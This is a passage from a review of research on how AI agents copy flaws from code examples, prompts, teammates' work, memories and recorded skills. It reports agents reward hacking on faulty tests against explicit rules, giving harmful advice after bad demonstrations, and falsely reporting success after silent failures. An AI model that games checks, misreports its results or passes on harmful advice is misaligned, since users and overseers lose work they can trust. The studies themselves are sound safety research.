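The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific bug in 69.9% of cases on average. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent explained that it was following other code in the project, which had a similar flaw.

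Agents rarely warned the user about the bug without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned it in its closing message in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three never did.

In most cases, then, the agent had the knowledge to recognise the bug but didn't use it while writing. A likely reason is that fitting new code into a project and searching that code for bugs are different tasks, and the agent was asked to do only the first. If so, asking for a review afterwards is an easy precaution, though the study doesn't establish how well it would work. The agents missed about three bugs in ten, and the researchers didn't test whether they could fix the ones they found. The researchers also asked only about code they already knew was vulnerable, so we don't know how often the agents would raise false alarms about sound code.

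The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than their reviews. An agent can see in its conversation that it opened a similar function, and may give that as the reason whether or not it was the cause. The better evidence for copying is that the agents produced more bugs when the researchers changed only the existing code.

The results also give users a reason to choose examples carefully. Agents copied safety checks as readily as they left them out, so fixing one function before pointing an agent to it could prevent the same bug in several new ones. If the function isn't fixed, the bug could spread, because each flawed copy that reaches the repository becomes another example. Sun and colleagues studied only one round of additions, but they found that five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether good or bad, when agents were told to follow the existing style.

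### Harmful answers as demonstrations or as evidence

The security holes had little effect beyond code where the same flaw could occur, but bad examples can sometimes affect a much wider range of behaviour. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They first noticed it when models they had fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaved on unrelated questions. Examples in a prompt can have the same effect without any training.

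Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether this depends on the harmful text itself or on how the prompt presents it. They put each set of eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports into prompts in two ways. In the demonstration version, each piece was an assistant's answer to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question for the model to answer. In the evidence version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts from documents to consult. The model answered 64 other questions. A second model judged the answers, and people who didn't know which version had produced them checked a sample of 320.

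Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the demonstrations with financial advice and 32.3% after those with sports advice, compared with less than 1% after the documents. The researchers repeated this with ten different sets of advice on each subject, and the demonstrations did more harm every time. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. One of these came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt. After the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

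The advice was identical in both versions, so its wording can't explain the gap. But the versions also differed in layout, and only the demonstrations included the users' questions. The researchers therefore tried several intermediate versions, using one set of financial advice.

| How the prompt presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
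| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout caused almost no harm once a label presented the answers as negative examples or other people's cases. The documents had been harmless, but they did more damage than the demonstrations when the prompt told the model to continue in the same style. So the advice did harm mainly when the prompt presented it as behaviour to continue. In a separate test, a model told to continue gave misaligned answers 54.3% of the time after harmful advice, but never after safe advice of about the same length.

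Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain much of this, since a model that continues a harmful style will give harmful answers. It is still surprising that advice about investments affected an answer about loneliness.

The effect depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap than Gemini, and its behavior depended more on where the advice came from. When told to continue, Grok often copied financial advice that appeared as its own earlier answers (35.2% misaligned) but rarely copied advice that appeared as tool output (under 2%), while Gemini copied both.

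In another test, a system message telling Gemini to treat the advice as untrusted evidence cut the rate of misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero. This instruction works for a document the agent only needs to consult, but it is much less useful for a recording, because the user wants the agent to do what the recording shows.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents that copied security holes under the basic prompt broke no explicit instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead gave agents a rule and then showed them a teammate breaking it. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the grading method. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session as one agent in each round. About four-fifths of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna.

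Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't.

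When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also increased when the team instructions included a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw no example, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

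Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance seems to give permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid's results suggest both. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the rejected cheats still cheated. In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, labelling the advice as a negative example removed its effect completely. The difference may be that Vaid's agents had a test they couldn't pass honestly, and even a rejected cheat showed them how to pass it.

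In the first experiment, every agent that cheated had learned the idea but written its own code, so software that looks for duplicated code wouldn't have caught them.

Vaid also varied who had written the cheat. All 84 agents copied it when it appeared to be a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. The second case is closer to what happens when an agent consults its past runs. Agents copied cheats written by other agents much more often than cheats written by the experimenters (48 of 84 versus 11 of 84). That could mean that human examples have less influence, or that these ones were less convincing.

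Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record labelled it as accepted. In networks of 256 agents that included one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, even though nothing in the record was labelled as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

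Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But it was also one of the five agents that Sun and colleagues tested on C and C++ code, and insecure examples lowered every agent's success rate by at least 25 points. So a model can refuse a shortcut that its instructions forbid and still copy a flaw that nobody has mentioned. An agent's refusal to cheat doesn't guarantee that it will notice mistakes in a demonstration.

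How readily agents cheat also depends on the model and the situation. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code written by models that had learned to cheat during training. With ten examples from the more influential of two such models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 5 17.4% and GPT-5.5 0.4%. But GPT-5.5 cheated in about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it tried again with the error messages. Asking the agents to review their own work reduced cheating by every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions.

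### From repositories to recordings

To test recordings directly, researchers could ask people to record the same workflow with and without a planted flaw, then run the resulting skills on new cases where the flaw would do harm. They would also need runs without any recording, to separate the harm of a bad example from the benefit of a good one. None of the studies here ran this experiment, so we can only infer how their findings apply to recordings.

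One reason to expect similar copying is that users record a workflow so that the agent will repeat it. Agents copied more security holes when told to follow the existing style, and Gemini copied harmful advice when told to continue in the same way. A user's approval of a skill may also have an effect like that of the "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments. An agent can match and copy earlier text in a recording, just as it does in a repository.

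Writing a skill can also preserve a flaw. *Work2Skill* tells the writing agent to replace recorded inputs with general descriptions, but to keep the procedural rules, the links between steps and the completion checks. Suppose the bug tracker warns of possible duplicates during the recording, and the developer dismisses the warning because they know there are none. That click looks like part of the procedure to the writing agent, so the finished skill may include an instruction to dismiss the warning every time.

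On the other hand, a skill leaves out much of what happened, and that might include the flaw. Vaid found some evidence for this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem and stayed in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. If skills work like those notes, they may leave out many bad habits.

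However, a flaw that gets into the written instructions can still do damage. Hu and colleagues took two models that had learned to cheat and had them write plans for other agents to carry out. Every model tested cheated at least occasionally when given plans from the more influential of the two, while plans from an ordinary model led to almost no cheating. Yu, Luo and colleagues found in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) that errors in stored experience can also carry over into skills.

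Written instructions can influence an agent more than the material they are based on. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model harmful requests along with either records of harmless past runs or skills distilled from those runs. The model took unsafe actions 5.9 to 16.0 percentage points more often with the skills. Neither format contained a planted flaw, so the result shows only how strongly each one influences the agent. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex similarly favored a project's instruction file over its code. When the two conflicted, the agents followed the code in only about 4% of choices, but adding a single sentence reversed the preference.

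The type of flaw also matters. Vaid's cheating results are probably the hardest to apply to recordings, because those agents faced a test they couldn't pass honestly, and a person recording a routine task rarely demonstrates cheating. The ETH results are a closer match, since the tasks were ordinary and the flaws looked like normal practice. But the insecure neighbours had every relevant kind of security hole, so the rates could be quite different for a typical recording.

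Reviews may also be less effective for recorded workflows. The agents in the ETH study could often recognise a memory bug because models have a lot of general knowledge about memory bugs. An agent can't use general knowledge to work out why this developer dismissed the duplicate warning, or whether the team would want it to do the same next time.

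## Experiments on examples that no longer fit

The insecure code in the ETH study was already insecure when agents copied it, but a sound example can also cause problems later. The bug tracker might change after the developer records a skill, or next month's bug might need different handling. Sometimes a lesson was wrong all along and only seemed to work. These problems look alike because in each case the agent repeats an old procedure and reports success, but they need different remedies.

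### A renamed field

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when software changes without warning. They built a small calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar named the field for an event's participants `attendees`, and the other named it `guests`. Other pairs differed in whether they numbered the days of the week from Monday or Sunday, or in whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest.

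The agent first completed a task on one version, then got a similar task in the same conversation, on either the same version or the other one. In a third condition, it did only the second task. Six models ran 12,624 episodes across all variations of the experiment.

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event with Frank and Paul and correctly listed them under `attendees`. The calendar then switched versions, and the agent received a new tool description that listed `guests` instead. When the user asked for a security review with Grace and Erin, the agent wrote `attendees` again. The calendar ignored the unknown field and saved an event with no participants, but the agent told the user it had scheduled the event. Without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and succeeded.

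Real software can fail just as silently. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown field without reporting an error. They also found that the top priority in the to-do app Todoist is 1 in some interfaces and 4 in others. An agent that learned what "priority 1" means from one kind of interface would get it backwards in the other.

The table shows how often the second task succeeded.

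| What the agent could look up | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The range of a number but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| The current fields, in the documentation only | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| The current fields, also in the tool description | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| The current meaning of a number, in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |

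In the first row, the documentation was incomplete. It might give a priority range of 1 to 4 without specifying which end is urgent. The user's earlier request supplied the missing meaning, and agents that had not seen it had to guess. These agents always got the month right when January was numbered 1, but only 40% of the time when it was numbered 0. An example is most useful here because the agent can't find the answer anywhere else, but that also means the documentation can't correct the example once it is out of date.

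### Why the agents stopped checking

Agents without an earlier task searched the documentation in every run when only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with an earlier task searched it in at most 6% of runs. Their reasoning mentioned the earlier task about equally often whether or not it was still valid. One model noticed that the field for an event's length had disappeared from the tool description, but used it anyway because it had worked before.

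The failures were also hard for a user to spot. The agent reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation.

Success depended almost entirely on whether the agent checked the saved result. In one set of 350 runs, the agent repeated the outdated call without checking afterwards in 184, and 183 of those failed. In another 97, it repeated the call but then checked, and it corrected the mistake in 94 of them. Qwen3.8-Flash checked after every change and nearly always recovered, while MiniMax-M3 never checked in that set and succeeded 5% of the time.

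More experience lowered the success rate on the changed software, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. An agent may therefore be least likely to recheck a skill that has worked for months.

Xu and colleagues also tested skills, using tasks that the agent couldn't do without information from the earlier task. The agent wrote a reusable script and a note, then loaded them in a new session. It succeeded 91% of the time when the software was the same and 61% when it had changed. This 30-point drop was smaller than the 53-point drop when the whole earlier conversation stayed in the context, but 92% of the notes still recorded the old field or value.

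A skill recorded from the screen might avoid some of these failures. If a web form no longer has an "attendees" box, for example, the agent has nowhere to type the names. But the agent may use a plugin instead of the form, and a reversed priority scale would be as easy to miss on the screen as in a tool call.

### Announcing a change or checking the result

The researchers then tried adding instructions or information to help agents that had learned on the other version. Where the last column has two figures, the second is for incomplete documentation.

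| What the researchers added | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50% | – | 3.9 |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | – | 4.0 |
| The same instruction beside the new request | 99% | 25% | 3.7 / 5.1 |
| An instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% | 69% | 6.5 / 10.6 |

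The notice referred agents to the documentation for details, but few consulted it. The standing instruction to search the documentation did harm. Agents followed it on the first task in 98% of runs, which left the old documentation in their context alongside the old call. They followed it on the second task in only 4% of runs, probably because they thought they already knew the answer. Placing the instruction beside the new request made every agent search, which solved the problem if the documentation contained the answer and barely helped if it didn't.

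Checking the result helped in both cases. The agents still made the outdated call first, but then saw the mistake and fixed it. This took more than twice as many model calls as when their experience was still valid, which took 2.9 to 3.1. The extra calls seem reasonable for a public bug report.

Having the software return the saved record after every change required fewer calls (4.6 per task) but was less effective. It raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the error and did nothing about it, so the agent also has to compare the record with the request.

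A check can only reveal what the software displays. Agents in this study saw a word such as "Highest" when they looked up a task's priority. If the bug tracker shows only "P2", reading it back won't reveal that the scale has been reversed. A skill is safer if it also states what the team means by P2, for example, that it is the second most urgent level.

### Recording the check

Researchers who study agents' memory often write the history of an earlier task themselves instead of having the agent do the task. Xu and colleagues tested whether this matters. In their written history, the agent made the correct call, then read back the saved record and confirmed it. Agents with this history in their context succeeded on the changed software 88% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that had done the earlier task themselves. When the written history left out the check, the success rate was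 58%. The check therefore accounts for 30 of the 42 percentage points between 88% and 46%, and it isn't clear what accounts for the other 12.

The check helped because agents copied the whole procedure, including the step that exposed the error. After a history that included a check, 84% looked at the saved result, compared with 30% after their own earlier task and 17% after the written history without a check. The same tendency to repeat earlier work made them use the outdated field.

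This suggests that a developer should keep recording after clicking Save. They can reopen the report and check the five fields, even though they know what they just typed. *Work2Skill* tells its skill-writing agent to keep completion checks, so a recorded check has a good chance of reaching the finished skill. But Xu and colleagues put the history directly into the conversation, and the habit of checking might not carry over as strongly through a skill.

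### How closely agents follow old work

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembled one in an agent's memory, the agent's output also tended to resemble the stored output. They call this experience-following. They found it in three agents, which mostly ran on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. An agent is more likely to find a close match as its memory grows, so it copies more.

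Copying is useful when the stored work is correct, but when it's wrong, the agent makes a similar error and may store that too. Xiong and colleagues call this spread of errors from task to task error propagation. To measure it in the driving agent, they kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions grew over time both when the agent stored everything and when a language model chose what to store.

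The agents did worse when they stored every run than when they added none. With a fixed set of examples, the patient-records agent was right 16.9% of the time and the driving agent 40.5%. When they stored all their own runs, accuracy fell to 13.0% and 32.5%. When they stored only outputs that agreed with the known answers, it rose to 38.9% and 50.9%. People who turn on a coding agent's automatic memory seldom have known answers to check its runs against.

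Even a memory that contains only successes can make an agent perform worse. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores. They gave the agents relevant past runs that had all succeeded but used an older command format. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 97 of 134 tasks (72.4%) without these runs and 27 (20.1%) with them. A 72-billion-parameter version dropped from 87.3% to 69.4%.

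The length of the examples may have been part of the problem. Cutting them to about an eighth of their length raised the smaller model's success rate by only three points and the larger one's by 11. Rewriting the outdated commands, which appeared in 19 of 877 lines, raised the rates to 82.1% and 88.1%, both above the rates without any examples. The smaller model also did better with newly collected runs than with none (79.9%), so past runs were not harmful in themselves.

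When someone knows exactly what has changed, the repair can be very small. If the tracker has renamed its "backend" label to "server", the developer can edit one line of the skill instead of recording the task again. The program that Li and colleagues used could make such repairs automatically, but only because they had supplied the list of old and new commands.

### Lessons that never worked

Some lessons were faulty from the start. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites. The agent had to list the code projects a user had contributed to that had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A". A model that could see this answer wrote a lesson advising the agent to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold.

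The agent retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" each time, although suitable projects existed. It failed each task in all eight attempts. The lesson is literally true, but it omits the main work in these tasks, which was finding out whether any project qualifies. A later version of the system produced a lesson with steps for doing this: open the user's projects, sort them by stars and check the numbers. With that lesson, the agent solved all three tasks in all eight attempts.

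Song and colleagues caution that they made two changes in between, so the comparison can't show which one mattered. They hid the correct answer from the model that wrote the lessons, and they stopped treating lucky successes as good examples.

Lucky successes occur in this benchmark. The automatic grader accepted 7,937 runs, and a model that reviewed the agents' reasoning flagged 412 of them as flukes. In 192 of the flukes, the expected answer was "N/A" and the grader counted the agent's failure to answer as correct. A memory that stores every accepted run would keep the flukes as examples of how to do the task.

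An agent can also turn a failure into bad advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, describe an agent that tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. When the payment fails, the agent concludes that its steps were in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again. This advice repeats the mistake and gives a wrong reason for the failure. In retail customer-service tasks with at least one failed run, 22% of the lessons that an agent drew from a single run of its own were of this type.

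Zhu and colleagues then picked new tasks for which the agent would normally retrieve a lesson that people had confirmed to be wrong, and ran them 60 times in each of three conditions. With the original lesson, the agent repeated the error in 50% of runs and completed the task in 40%. When the researchers removed the lesson, the error rate fell to 30% and the success rate rose to 55%. When they corrected it, the figures were 20% and 65%.

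Correcting a lesson probably works better than deleting it because the model is prone to the mistake anyway, as the 30% shows. These results apply only to cases chosen because the agent would retrieve a bad lesson. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different tasks the 60 runs covered, so the exact percentages could change considerably in a larger test.

Reviewing lessons before storing them helps, but it also discards some correct ones. Zhu and colleagues had two models do each task twice and a third model draft lessons from all four runs. They kept a lesson only if both of the first two models approved it. This rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons and 18% of the correct ones. The reviewers read the evidence but did not try out the lessons, so they could miss a mistake they had both made themselves.

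Comparing several attempts also makes it easier to tell a sound method from a lucky one. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 64.2% of WebArena tasks with no memory, 61.3% with lessons drawn from each attempt separately, and 70.1% with lessons drawn from comparing eight attempts. The two sets of lessons may also have differed in number and length. A user's recording is a single attempt too, but a person who does the job every week is less likely than an agent to succeed by accident.

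### Errors that outlast the lesson

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the lesson also shapes the runs in which the agent follows it. If the agent later draws new lessons from those runs, it can learn the same mistake again.

Suppose the bug-report skill wrongly fixes the priority at P2. After ten uses, the agent's memory holds ten reports marked P2. If the agent treated these as independent evidence, then with four possible priorities they would favour a fixed priority over a varying one by about 262,000 (4⁹) to 1. But all ten reports came from the same guess. Even if the developer deleted the skill, the agent might write it again from those reports.

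Wang and colleagues tested a system that keeps an agent's past runs but not the lessons from them. The system writes new guidance for a task when that seems useful and discards it afterwards. They compared this with storing the guidance for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Discarding the guidance | Storing the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
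| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance lowered success in all four comparisons, but that doesn't prove that errors passed from lessons into runs and then into new lessons. Wang and colleagues labelled a lesson suspect if the agent did noticeably worse on tasks where it retrieved that lesson. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons from runs that had used suspect lessons were more often suspect themselves. They present this only as an association. Because the label depends on how the agent did on those tasks, the pattern could mean that some lessons come up mainly on hard tasks.

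This seems to conflict with *Experience Rot*, where short notes did less harm than the full record of an earlier task, but the two results may involve different kinds of error. When a call is outdated, the full record contains the exact call for the agent to copy, while a note may leave it out. When the agent has misunderstood the task, a short lesson can turn the misunderstanding into a rule and omit the details that would contradict it.

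If a skill turns out to be wrong, its own runs are poor evidence for repairing it, because the skill influenced them. A deliberate recording is better evidence because the person made it before the skill existed, so it makes sense to keep the recording and rebuild the skill from it.

### Lessons that fit only some cases

A correct lesson can also fail when the software hasn't changed, because the new case is different. One WebArena task was to find the customer with the most completed orders in an online shop. The shop's software has a ready-made report of orders per customer, but it counts incomplete orders too. Some attempts used this report and still got the right name. A procedure recorded from one of these attempts would work until incomplete orders changed which customer came first.

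Song and colleagues' system compared the attempts and added to the lesson that the agent should use the report only if orders of every status counted, and should otherwise filter the full list. The next task was to find who had completed the second-most orders. The agent got it right in all eight attempts with this lesson and in two of eight with no memory.

The agent still has to notice when no stored lesson fits. The system searches for the five most similar lessons, and then a model picks one or none. For the 363 tasks that had a lesson from the same type of question in memory, the model picked such a lesson 75% of the time. For the 389 tasks that had none, it picked nothing only 62% of the time. Requiring a higher similarity raised that to 72%, but then the system found the right lesson for only a third of the tasks that had one.

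The 62% figure slightly overstates the problem, because a lesson from another type of question can sometimes help. For example, a lesson about finding the price range of Canon printers also worked for other brands. But similarity is a poor guide to exceptions, because a search program can barely distinguish a test failure that exposes a security hole from an ordinary one.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

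In nearly all of these experiments, the examples were the agent's own runs or lessons drawn from them. The history with the added check is the closest to a deliberate demonstration, and researchers wrote it by hand. *Work2Skill* used people's recordings, but its altered tasks changed the request and not the application. None of these studies recorded a person's workflow and then ran the resulting skill after the software had changed. Xu and colleagues do cite one study in which agents that relied on stored workflows lost 11 to 14 points when a website's design changed.

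If a skill starts to go wrong, the developer can first repeat the recorded case in a test copy of the tracker. If that now fails, the software has probably changed. The developer can then update the affected lines and add a check of the saved report, which may also catch the next change. It also helps to have the agent read the current documentation, provided that the documentation covers the detail that changed and the request includes the instruction to read it.

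If the recorded case still works, the new case may need different treatment. A completion check won't catch this, because a report that publishes a security hole can still have all five fields the skill requires. The developer has to add the exception to the skill's description.

The recorded case would also still work if the lesson had been wrong from the start, just as "N/A" was the right answer to the task that produced it. So someone who knows the job has to read the skill and ask why each step is there. Replacing a wrong step with the right one is better than just deleting it. The developer should also remove the runs that followed the old version, or the agent may learn the mistake again.

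## Studies of people who teach by demonstration

A person can correct a skill they taught an agent only if they can tell what the agent learned. In a few small studies, researchers have watched people teach systems by demonstration, mostly for web tasks or for giving feedback to programming students. Participants usually liked demonstrating but had more trouble noticing what the system had misunderstood.

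### Recording a web task

Li and colleagues built ALLOY as a Chrome extension. It records clicks, typing and page visits, and details of the page elements involved. One language model extracts the person's goals and constraints, another groups the actions into phases, and a third combines the results into a workflow. The workflow appears beside the web page as a diagram of boxes joined by lines, and it updates as the person works. Each box is a subtask with written instructions for the agent that will carry it out. People can add, delete, reconnect or re-record boxes, or rewrite the instructions.

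To reuse a workflow in ALLOY, the person describes what is different this time. One model replaces specific values in the old workflow, such as a product name, with placeholders, and another fills them in to suit the new request. ALLOY can therefore use that description to determine what to change. But if a developer described the next bug without mentioning its priority, the model would still have to guess whether to keep P2 from the old workflow.

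The study had 12 participants aged 20 to 24, and all but one had used web agents before. Each person did three tasks in a one-hour session: one by demonstration, one by building a workflow by hand in ALLOY's editor, and one by prompting a single agent. The table shows how many were satisfied with their first attempt.

| Task | Demonstration | Built by hand | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posting about a trip on social media | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
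| Planning a weekend away | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Researching changes to US visa rules | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

These counts don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that demonstration outperformed both alternatives. Building by hand did slightly better than demonstration, and demonstration's whole lead over prompting came from the easiest task. On the two harder tasks, prompting satisfied six people out of eight and demonstration five. The ratings favoured demonstration more clearly. On those tasks, people rated their overall experience at 6.13 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.00 with prompting. So the study's evidence that people find demonstrating easier is stronger than its evidence that demonstrating gets better results.

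All 12 participants also adapted a recorded workflow to a similar task within two attempts. Nobody tried this with the other two methods, so there is nothing to compare it with.

Participants could fix the structure of a workflow before running it. One saw that ALLOY had put independent subtasks in sequence, and reconnected them to run at the same time. Participants tended to find wrong details only after running the workflow. One saw incorrect departure information in the results and rewrote the instructions in the corresponding box of the workflow diagram. Only two of the 12 noticed that the diagram was changing while they demonstrated, though most wanted control over how ALLOY generated it. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so we don't know how many the participants missed.

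Users couldn't correct some things in the diagram because ALLOY didn't support conditions, loops or error recovery. For example, a developer could have typed a warning about security bugs into a box, but couldn't have drawn a branch that sent those bugs to the security team instead of the public tracker.

### Turning a correction into a rule

Tang and colleagues designed ValiAssist to help determine when a demonstrated edit should be repeated. Suppose an instructor reads AI-written feedback on a student's program and adds an invitation to office hours. The edit shows what to add, but not when to add it again. The instructor might want it for every student, or only for students whose code has serious problems. ValiAssist might propose a rule to add the invitation when the code has severe issues and the feedback doesn't already include one.

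The reason for an edit is often outside the text that the instructor changed. Tang and colleagues first watched ten people review feedback without the tool. In 70% of 178 cases, the reviewers looked at the student's code as well as the feedback message. Similarly, the reason to keep a security bug private is in the test failure, not in the tracker's form.

ValiAssist generates several candidate rules, runs each on the original feedback, and selects the one whose output is closest to the instructor's edit. This is a good way to test what a rule does, but it reveals little about when the rule should apply, because a rule for every student and a rule only for students with severe issues would produce the same edit in the original case.

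The researchers tested the system on 240 cases with known answers. When it correctly applied a rule, two raters gave a sample of the revised feedback an average of 4.73 out of 5. But it correctly judged whether a rule applied in only 68% of cases, and applying every rule in every case would have scored about 54%.

Written descriptions of the rules did no better. A different method, which used descriptions by the people who had made the edits, scored 65%. Judging from its precision and recall, it applied a rule in about three-quarters of the cases where it shouldn't have, compared with about a third for ValiAssist. However, ValiAssist missed more of the cases where a rule did apply. Both methods used GPT-4o. Current models would probably do better, but they would still have to interpret a written condition such as "severe issues" in every new case.

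Instructors can check where a rule applies by running it on other students' work. ValiAssist highlights the passages that matched and shows which parts of the condition were true. If a rule about code examples misses the short ones inside sentences, the instructor can select a few and add them as examples of what the rule should match.

Tang and colleagues tested this with 16 people with teaching and programming experience. Each used ValiAssist and a version in which the rules were ordinary sentences. They made rules from five pieces of feedback, applied them to 35 more, and then repaired two faulty rules. With ValiAssist, the feedback they approved satisfied 91% of their own rules, compared with 57% for the other version. Their repaired rules were right in 77% of test cases, compared with 32%.

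Participants also revised their rules more often with ValiAssist, making an average of 2.75 edits while applying them, compared with 0.44 with the plain-language version. One person using that plain-language version wrote five rules, never returned to them, and kept accepting feedback that broke most of them.

It isn't clear which feature helped, because the versions differed in how people created rules, how the rules looked and how the system displayed matches. Demonstration may not have mattered most, since five participants preferred to create rules by describing them. The 77% measures how well people repair a rule they already know is faulty, but a developer reviewing a new skill isn't warned of a fault.

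### Ways to settle what a recording leaves open

A developer and an agent could clarify the bug-report skill in several ways. The table shows when each method would reveal two of the skill's errors: it always sets the priority to P2, and it makes no exception for security holes.

| Method | Reveals the wrongly fixed priority | Reveals the missing exception |
|---|---|---|
| Preview on other bugs | If one of them needs a different priority | If one of them is a security hole |
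| Question from the agent | If it asks whether P2 is always right | If it asks about security holes, or prompts the developer to think of them |
| Narration | If the developer explains why they chose P2 | If the developer thinks of the exception |
| Second demonstration | If the second bug has a different priority | If the developer demonstrates a security hole |
| Editing the skill | If the developer questions that line | If the developer notices that something is absent |

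In a preview, the agent shows what it would do without doing it. For example, it could list the reports it would have filed for last month's test failures. An outage marked P2 would stand out. The exception, a failure that exposes a security hole, is harder to catch this way. If 2% of failures are of this kind, a random sample of 35 has only a 51% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of 149. The agent could sample more efficiently by choosing unusual failures.

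People have long preferred checking results to reading code. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) reports that reading an inferred program didn't give users enough confidence in it, even if they could program. There is less evidence on previews. In *Just Like This* (forthcoming, 2027), El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto had 12 people animate 3D scenes with speech and hand movements, using a system that previewed the motion. Participants reported finishing 89% of trials, compared with 47% when they could only speak. But the study compared ways of giving instructions and didn't test the previews separately. It also found no reliable difference in accuracy.

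Systems that learn from demonstration have also long asked users questions. Peridot, an early system that learned user interfaces from examples, asked people to confirm what it had inferred. PUMICE, a later system for phone apps, asked them to explain concepts it hadn't learned. In *Interactive Task and Concept Learning from Natural Language Instructions and GUI Demonstrations* (2019), ten people used PUMICE to create four automations that included conditions. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure how much the questions helped.

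A specific question from the agent looks like the most promising way to uncover the missing exception. The agent may have learned that teams usually keep security bugs private, so it could ask, "Should I also file security holes in the public tracker?" The developer then only has to recognise the exception. None of these studies tested this, so it is an inference from how the methods work.

The evidence for narration is even less direct, because none of the studies compared the same demonstration with and without it. El Alaoui and colleagues tested the reverse, adding gestures to speech. The shape-collecting game in *Show or tell?* gives some reason to think narration helps, though words were much less useful there when the teacher couldn't see what mattered.

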